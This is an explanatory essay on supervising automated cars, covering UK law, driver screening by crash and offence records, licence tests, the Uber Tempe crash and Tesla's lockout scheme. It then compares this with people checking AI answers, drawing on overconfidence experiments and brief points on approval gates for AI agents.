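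Conditional automation needs new law because the person in the driving seat is allowed to look away. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the "user-in-charge". While an authorised automated feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car drives illegally, for example by running a red light.

In other respects the user still counts as the driver. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that users must be awake, stay in the driving seat, hold a suitable licence and be within the limits for alcohol and drugs. They do not have to show that they can take over well. They may watch the car's built-in screen but not use a mobile phone.

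The immunity ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out. If that time is ten seconds and an offence happens eight seconds after the request, while the car is still driving itself, the user is immune. If the offence happens after eleven seconds, the user is responsible even if he has not touched the wheel, unless it happened because the car failed to deal safely with his lack of response.

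A driver who takes over in time may still have to deal with a situation the car created. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects him only if his own driving did not contribute by falling below the standard of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". Overconfidence in his own skill is no defence. The threat of prosecution gives drivers a reason to judge their ability accurately, but someone who considers himself careful and competent may not think the threat applies to him.

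In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, the UK government proposes a similar standard for the car. It must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is safer than the average one. According to the consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority defines such a driver, when assessing automated lane keeping, as somebody good enough to start training as a driving examiner. But the person who takes over from the car needs only an ordinary licence. The draft principles leave out the handover itself, which the government intends to cover in other rules.

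None of this applies on British roads yet, because the government cannot authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the principles should come before it for approval in 2027. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations. An earlier law, from 2018, let ministers list vehicles as automated, but they had listed none by June 2026, according to the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026).

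### Excluding drivers by crash record

Licensed drivers include people who have crashed several times. In a simulator experiment with 48 drivers, those with three or more past crashes braked later than the others after a takeover request. A regulator might therefore reasonably consider limiting how many past crashes a person can have and still be allowed to supervise an automated car.

The invented population of 900 ordinary and 100 high-risk drivers shows what such a limit would do. Over five years, an ordinary driver can expect 0.4 crashes and a high-risk driver 1.2. If crashes happen at random at those rates, the chance of three or more is

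1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

where λ is the expected number. This gives 0.8% for an ordinary driver and 12% for a high-risk one. The table compares this limit with stricter ones.

| Crashes in five years that lead to exclusion | High-risk drivers excluded (of 100) | Ordinary drivers excluded (of 900) | Ordinary drivers as a share of those excluded | Excluded drivers' share of next year's crashes |
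|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 12 | 7 | 37% | 4% |
| 2 or more | 34 | 55 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 or more | 70 | 297 | 81% | 42% |

The three-crash limit misses 88 of the 100 high-risk drivers, and more than a third of the 19 drivers it excludes are ordinary drivers who had bad luck. Even if all 19 stopped driving, 96% of next year's crashes would still happen. The strictest limit covers many more crashes, but only because it excludes over a third of all drivers.

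Real records would work less well because crashes are a noisy measure of risk and official files miss many of them. De Winter and colleagues' figures suggest that the files contain about a third of crashes. At that rate, the three-crash limit in this example would catch about one of the 100 high-risk drivers.

### Excluding drivers by offences

Drivers commit offences far more often than they crash, so a record of offences might identify dangerous drivers sooner. Researchers who pooled 99 studies found an average correlation of 0.18 between offences and crashes over about three years, so offences account for only about 3% of the variation in crashes between drivers. Luck affects both crash and offence records, since a speeding driver gets a fine only if a camera or police officer is there.

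Regulators would have to use official records, which usually show a weaker link than drivers' own reports do. In Australia and New Zealand, the average correlation was 0.14 for self-reported crashes and offences, but 0.03 for those in official records.

The link is clearer among new drivers followed for longer. *Driving offences and risk of subsequent crash in novice drivers* (Möller, Cullen and colleagues, 2022) studied 20,781 young people in New South Wales who had recently started driving on their own. They answered a survey in 2003 or 2004 that included a question on how their driving compared with other people's. The researchers then counted their offences up to the end of 2006 and their recorded crashes over the next ten years.

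| Offences up to 2006 | Drivers | Rated themselves "much better" than others | Crashed in 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,921 | 16% | 10% |
| One | 4,644 | 20% | 13% |
| Two | 1,825 | 24% | 15% |
| Three or more | 1,391 | 27% | 22% |

The drivers who went on to commit the most offences had rated themselves most highly. Because the ratings came first, the offences the researchers counted can't have influenced them. But the drivers with three or more offences drove almost twice as many hours a week as those with none, and more of them were men (73% compared with 38%). The table doesn't adjust for these differences, so it can't show that confidence led to the offences.

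Möller and colleagues found that drivers with three or more offences crashed 2.25 times as often as those with none, after adjusting for sex, driving hours and many other factors. These included self-rated ability, risk-taking, training and drug use, and adjusting for those four barely changed the result. A regulator would therefore learn much more about crash risk from drivers' offences than from asking them how well they drive.

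Offences are still a poor basis for excluding individuals. Of the 1,391 drivers with three or more offences, 1,080 had no recorded crash in the following ten years. Excluding all 1,391 would have removed only about one in eight of the drivers who crashed.

The type of offence also matters. Drivers caught at no more than 15 km/h over the limit did not have a reliably higher crash rate. Those with a reckless driving offence had three times the rate of crashes that hospitalised or killed them, though only 20 of these 1,087 drivers had such a crash. If a regulator does screen people, it should look for serious offences and ignore minor speeding.

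All of these figures concern ordinary driving, so neither the pooled studies nor the Australian one shows how well the same drivers would supervise an automated car. A man who speeds because he enjoys it may be a bored and careless supervisor, or he may supervise well because the car sets the speed.

In 2021 and 2022, Tesla tried screening American owners by their recorded driving instead, giving early access to its supervised system partly according to a score based on hard braking, close following and similar behaviour. A car can collect such data every day, so luck affects it less than crash records. But the data mostly describes how people drive, and de Winter and colleagues' experiment with Porsche employees found only moderate links between driving style and takeovers.

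### What a licence test could examine

A test could measure the relevant skill directly, but the British government has not decided whether to require one. In a call for evidence that closed on 5 March 2026, it asked whether users-in-charge should have special training, what they should learn, and how often they should repeat the training or take a test.

In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) looked for possible test criteria by watching eight expert assessors from CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation, who train new examiners. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden professional driver imitated conditional automation by driving the car through real traffic jams.

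The sessions lasted 73 minutes on average. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took over another 43 times without a request. They said what they were thinking throughout. A language model sorted the transcripts into themes, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings.

The instructions allowed the assessors to look away from the road, but most kept watching it. When a takeover request came, they checked their mirrors and looked for the reason. If they couldn't see a reason, they were confused, and one assessor wondered what he had done wrong. They also took over when the car left such a large gap that other drivers might get annoyed.

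Bazilinskyy and colleagues did not ask the assessors to design a test. One assessor came closest, hoping that candidates would take over in time to change lanes. The researchers drew up their own criteria from what the assessors said and did. Under these criteria, a candidate should check all around the car before steering or braking, look for the reason for the takeover request, and confirm whether the automation is on or off. The candidate should also take over without a request when the car is disrupting traffic.

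The last of these criteria could encourage confident drivers to interfere if examiners reward every voluntary takeover. In the simulator studies of critical braking, drivers who took over from a car that was already handling the situation often made it more dangerous. Candidates should also have to recognise when not to take over.

The assessors supervised the car as attentively as partial automation requires, although their system allowed them to look away. Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that candidates should prove they can supervise actively before they may use a system that doesn't require it, much as pilots learn to fly by hand before using advanced autopilots. That order would make sense for teaching, but owners of such cars will often have looked away for a long time before a takeover. The test should therefore include at least one takeover that begins while the candidate is watching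 a film or reading a message.

A short test also can't show how someone behaves after months of use. The Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether attention fades during a long, uneventful drive and leaves time for only a few takeovers. A driver who mishandles one takeover in 20 has an 86% chance of getting through three without a mistake. To be 95% sure that a candidate mishandles fewer than one in 20, an examiner would need to see 59 good takeovers in a row.

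So a test can identify people who don't know what the warning means or who grab the wheel without looking, but it can't certify that the others are reliable. Passing might also make them overconfident, as the skid courses did. The test also needs a pass mark based on ordinary drivers, whom the Dutch experiment did not include.

### A professional supervisor in Tempe

If ordinary owners are unreliable supervisors, a company could employ people to supervise its cars, as Uber did while testing its driving software. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had trained the woman in the driving seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over when necessary.

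The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path. It gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

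Employing supervisors solves some problems, because an employer can choose them, train them on one system, limit their shifts and dismiss those who break the rules. A carmaker has much less control over its customers. Still, this operator used her phone even though Uber prohibited it. She might well have passed a driving test or a takeover test that evening, because an examiner beside her would have kept her off the phone.

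A professional also spends far more time watching than most owners do, and repeated uneventful trips make it easy to expect another. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It did not find that she overrated her driving skill, so the crash is not evidence of such overconfidence.

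Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The threat of punishment had not kept her attentive. Only the company could have put a second person back in the car or checked the recordings. An authority that approves tests with professional supervisors should therefore ask how the employer selects them and how it checks on them during a shift.

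### Suspending drivers after misuse

A suspension scheme restricts a driver's access to the automation based on how they use it. Tesla has run one in the United States. Under the version in its 2024 owner's manuals, a driver who ignores several warnings loses access for the rest of the trip and receives a "strikeout". After five strikeouts, or three in a car without a cabin camera, the driver loses access for about a week.

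This can work better than screening by crashes because people misuse the system much more often than they crash. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 owners are habitually inattentive and trigger two lockouts a month on average, while the other 950 average one every ten months. A carmaker suspends any owner who has three lockouts in a calendar month. If lockouts occur at random at those rates, it will suspend 16 of the 50 inattentive owners in the first month. Within six months, it will have suspended 45 of them and about one of the other 950.

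The result depends on how well the car detects misuse. The Philadelphia driver's car classified her as attentive while she probably had a phone in front of her, so those seconds would not have counted against her. The camera may also repeatedly misread particular people, for example because of their glasses or the shape of their eyes. If it misread ten attentive owners and gave them two false lockouts a month, the scheme would suspend nine of them within six months. Drivers therefore need a way to appeal, and someone at the company has to review the evidence.

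Suspension also comes after the misuse, and a driver can crash before the third lockout, so it can only supplement the warnings and lockouts that work during a trip. A week may be too short to change drivers' habits. The carmaker should check whether returning drivers get fewer lockouts than before, and extend the suspension if they don't.

### Fairness, privacy and driving manually instead

People excluded from using automation usually keep their licences and can drive the same car manually. Excluding them therefore prevents crashes only if they crash more often when supervising the automation than when driving themselves.

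Suppose a high-risk driver has 0.24 crashes a year when driving manually and 0.16 with automation. Barring the 12 high-risk drivers who exceed the three-crash limit from using it would cause about one extra crash a year. If their rate with automation were 0.32 instead, barring them would prevent about one. Nobody has published a comparison that shows which rate is closer to the truth. Poor drivers may make poor supervisors, but they have the most to gain from a car that keeps its distance and stays in its lane.

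The case for suspending a driver's access to the automation is stronger when the reason is misuse, because owners in the IIHS survey were more likely to do other things with the automation on than with it off. A driver who reads messages while the car steers may put his phone down if he has to steer. But he might keep reading, which would be worse, so the carmaker should leave emergency braking and distraction warnings on during a suspension.

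Excluding drivers by their record would also affect some groups more than others. In Möller and colleagues' data, a limit of three offences would exclude 11% of the young men and 3% of the young women. It would exclude 7.5% of drivers from the most disadvantaged areas and 5% of those from the least disadvantaged. Some of this may reflect real differences in driving, but people who drive more also have more chances to get caught, so a delivery driver could lose access because of the hours he works.

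Losing access to automation matters most to people who find driving tiring or difficult. An older woman who relies on it for the motorway drive to her daughter's house might stop making the trip. Safety may justify that loss if she fails a takeover test. It is harder to justify excluding her for three crashes in five years, because more than a third of people with that record could be ordinary drivers.

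Each option also requires different information about the driver. A test requires only a certificate, while excluding drivers by their record gives the carmaker access to a customer's crashes or offences. Suspension requires the car to keep a history of the driver's attention. A shared car also has to identify the driver, or a husband could lose the system because his wife used her phone.

The data that Britain's Law Commissions have recommended storing as a minimum would not be enough for this, because they don't show who was in the driving seat. They cover when and where the automation goes on or off, the car requests a takeover, or the car detects a collision. The UK government says that sharing information for an unauthorised purpose is a criminal offence under the British law. A carmaker could limit the intrusion by recognising drivers inside the car, storing only the number of lockouts,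 and keeping video only when a driver appeals.

A regulator can let licensed drivers supervise automated cars, require a short test for conditional automation, and suspend people who repeatedly misuse the system, without excluding anyone because of their crash record. A bad record could still justify extra protection, such as more time to take over or a lower top speed with the automation on. Before barring a group, the regulator should ask carmakers for that group's crash rates per kilometre with the automation on and off, on similar roads.

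## People who supervise other AI systems

Checking a chatbot's answer before using it is similar to supervising a car's automated driving. In both cases, the software does most of the work but sometimes makes mistakes, and the person is responsible for the result. Several experiments have measured both how well people did with an AI's help and how well they thought they had done. The experiments mostly used logic puzzles and participants recruited online, so the results may not apply to doctors or programmers who check an AI's work as part of their job.

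### Ignoring good advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 online workers multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. By design, the AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
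|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

Anyone who had accepted every answer from the AI would have got 67% right. The overestimators did much worse, partly because they often rejected good advice. He and colleagues conclude that inflated self-assessment makes people rely too little on AI.

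The grouping exaggerates the evidence for this, as sorting drivers by test score does, because a low score by itself makes overestimation more likely. The AI was usually right, so ignoring its advice lowered people's scores and moved some of them into the overestimating group. Participants made their estimates after answering, so the experiment can't show whether overconfidence made them ignore the advice.

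The three groups reported similar trust in the AI, so distrust doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Apparently, people can trust an adviser as much as others do and still follow its advice less often.

Some participants then got a four-question tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions. Among the 87 people whose first estimates had been wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions out of six. Regression to the mean probably explains some of that improvement.

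Better self-assessment did not clearly lead to better answers. The overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which could be chance, while the underestimators' fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators too sure of themselves, or that seeing the AI's mistakes made them less willing to follow its advice. But the underestimators had been selected partly for unusually good scores, so their accuracy was likely to fall anyway. Participants who had the tutorial did not perform significantly better afterwards than those who had not.

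### Judging one's own score with ChatGPT

The best-known recent experiments are by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law-school admission test, using ChatGPT at least once for each. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly better than the people using it.

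In a second experiment, the researchers added a group without AI and offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Solved (of 20) | Estimated | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by almost four problems, but people overestimated their performance by about the same amount with or without it. Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore misleading. The first experiment had suggested that AI made overestimation worse, but its comparison group came from earlier grammar and logic research by Jansen and colleagues. The second experiment is better evidence because it had its own comparison group.

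People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. With ChatGPT, they rated their confidence at 86 out of 100 on average when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person had been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without AI.

Participants in the first experiment also guessed how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. Their average guess was 17.7, about four too many. Since most of them relied heavily on ChatGPT, they may have overestimated their joint score mainly because they trusted the software too much, rather than because they were overconfident in their own reasoning. They did seem to overrate their own reasoning too, guessing that they would have solved 11.6 problems without help, when people in the comparison group solved 9.5.

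Aalto University also reports that greater AI literacy brings more overconfidence. In both experiments, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlations were only about 0.2. Participants rated their own knowledge in a questionnaire, so the result may just show that people who rate themselves highly on one thing tend to do so on another.

The university says that the Dunning–Kruger effect "vanishes" with AI. The researchers' statistical model supports this, but the lowest scorers still overestimated their results by more than the highest scorers did. An employer therefore can't safely assume that weak performers who use AI judge themselves as accurately as strong ones.

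### Longer explanations and better feedback

An AI that shows its reasoning gives people more to check. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps in a study of 559 people. It used ten logic problems, chosen so that the AI was right only half the time. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer and a short summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and then chose whether to reveal the answer.

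| | Solved (of 10) | Estimated | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.2 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Answer and summary | 6.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Full reasoning first | 5.5 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

People who saw the full reasoning scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who saw only the answer, but their estimates of their own scores were no lower. However, this group used a different AI model from the other two. Both models performed equally well on the chosen problems, but one may still have been easier to work with or better at answering follow-up questions. The comparison between the answer and the summary is more reliable because both groups used the same model. Summaries increased trust in the AI without improving scores or estimates.

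In all three groups, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations of 0.10 or less. This is weaker evidence of poor insight than it looks, because there may have been little real difference in ability for people to detect. If everyone had the same 62% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would spread the scores about as widely as they were spread in the answer-only group. The correlations were higher, at 0.32 and 0.34, in the earlier experiments, which had 20 problems. Luck has less effect on the average overestimation, because good and bad luck largely cancel out across a group.

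Feedback can change how people use an AI without changing how well they judge themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, reports that feedback about their own thinking led participants to hand over less of the work to an AI assistant, but did not help them predict their scores on a six-question test more accurately. Those who got the feedback scored 0.60 questions more than they had predicted, and those who used the AI without it scored 0.53 more. Individual errors varied as widely with the feedback as without it. Participants in every group underestimated themselves on average, so people who work with AI do not always overestimate themselves.

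Choosing to ask an AI for advice may impair people's judgment of their own accuracy more than seeing the advice does. In the first of two studies in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy among people who had asked for advice. In the second, showing people the advice had no such effect. The paper concludes that the decision to rely on the AI causes the problem. But the people who asked may have been those who found the task hard and were already worse at judging their answers.

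The same paper cites research in which exercises such as treating a judgement as a bet helped people decide when to follow an AI, but were not enough on their own. As with drivers, improving self-assessment therefore seems useful but unreliable as a safeguard.

### How driving differs from other oversight

None of these experiments involved driving, and driving experiments can't show how well someone would check a contract or a medical report. A designer can still compare what supervising a car and checking a document require of a person.

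| | Supervising or taking over a car | Checking an AI's answer before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often less than ten seconds | Usually minutes or hours |
| When a mistake shows | Within seconds, if it leads to a crash | Perhaps weeks later, or never |
| Can the person do the task alone? | Usually, though takeovers are unfamiliar | Not always |
| Is there a safe stop? | Slowing or stopping, which can also be dangerous | Usually, by not using the answer yet |

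People checking an AI's work usually have more time than drivers do, so calculations of time budgets are irrelevant to most checking. A reviewer who is unsure can look something up or ask a colleague, but people don't necessarily use the time they have. According to Aalto University, most participants in a study rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer.

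Requiring people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can make them use the time, though a driver with three seconds to brake can't do this. He et al. cite an experiment in which this and similar measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But participants in their own study had to answer first and still averaged 57%, compared with the AI's 67%. Answering first may stop people from accepting all of the AI's advice, but it doesn't help them tell which advice to reject.

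Mistakes in an AI system's answer are also harder to notice than a stopped lorry. A camera can show whether a driver is looking at the road, but it can't show whether a reviewer is checking a report or only reading it. An employer could plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches. A driving test is too short for the 59 takeovers needed to show that a candidate rarely mishandles one, but an employer could plant 59 errors over several months. Somebody would have to remove any that the reviewer missed.

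Planted errors would also give reviewers feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. The employer should first ask reviewers to predict their catch rate, and should hold back some errors for a later test. Otherwise, a reviewer who learns to recognise the planted errors may appear to improve without getting better at finding real ones.

The greatest difference from driving is whether the person can do the task alone. Most licensed drivers can brake for a stopped car once they notice it. In the ChatGPT experiments, people without help solved fewer than half of the problems, so a careful person could easily reject a right answer. Heavy use of AI may weaken people's ability to do tasks alone. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which students who had used ChatGPT did 17% worse in exams than a comparison group, although it had improved their results while they were using it.

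Suppose a person and an AI give different answers, exactly one of them is right, and their mistakes are independent. If the person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, the chance that the AI is right this time is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

People without AI solved 9.7 of 20 problems, so p is about 0.49, and ChatGPT's score gives a q of about 0.68. The AI would therefore be right in about 70% of these disagreements. A person who thinks they can solve 13.6 problems, the unaided group's average estimate of their own score, would put that figure at 50% and override the AI too often. A person who judged their own ability correctly but thought ChatGPT could solve 17.7 problems would put it at 89% and override the AI too rarely.

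Overconfidence in oneself and overconfidence in the AI therefore push people in opposite directions, as they can in a car. Correcting only one can make decisions worse. An employer should measure how well each reviewer does without the AI, how well the AI does alone, and whether the reviewer's changes improve the AI's answers.

The driver's brake normally takes effect at once, but that rule doesn't apply to changing an AI system's answer. Braking usually reduces harm even when the driver has misunderstood the situation, whereas a new answer isn't inherently safer than the one it replaces. The closest equivalent to braking is withholding the answer, which a reviewer should be able to do immediately. Changing a high-stakes answer could require a second person or an independent test.

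Withholding works only if the system hasn't acted yet. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself, might send a payment or delete a file before anybody reads its report. Supervising an agent is more like supervising a car, in that the person may have only seconds to step in. The designer can often avoid this by making the agent wait for approval before any action it can't undo, so that a payment isn't sent if nobody replies.

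Some tasks cannot be paused safely. If an AI controls a patient's medication, stopping the dose could be as dangerous as continuing it. Such a system needs a fallback that works without the supervisor, just as a car needs a way to reach safety when its driver doesn't respond.
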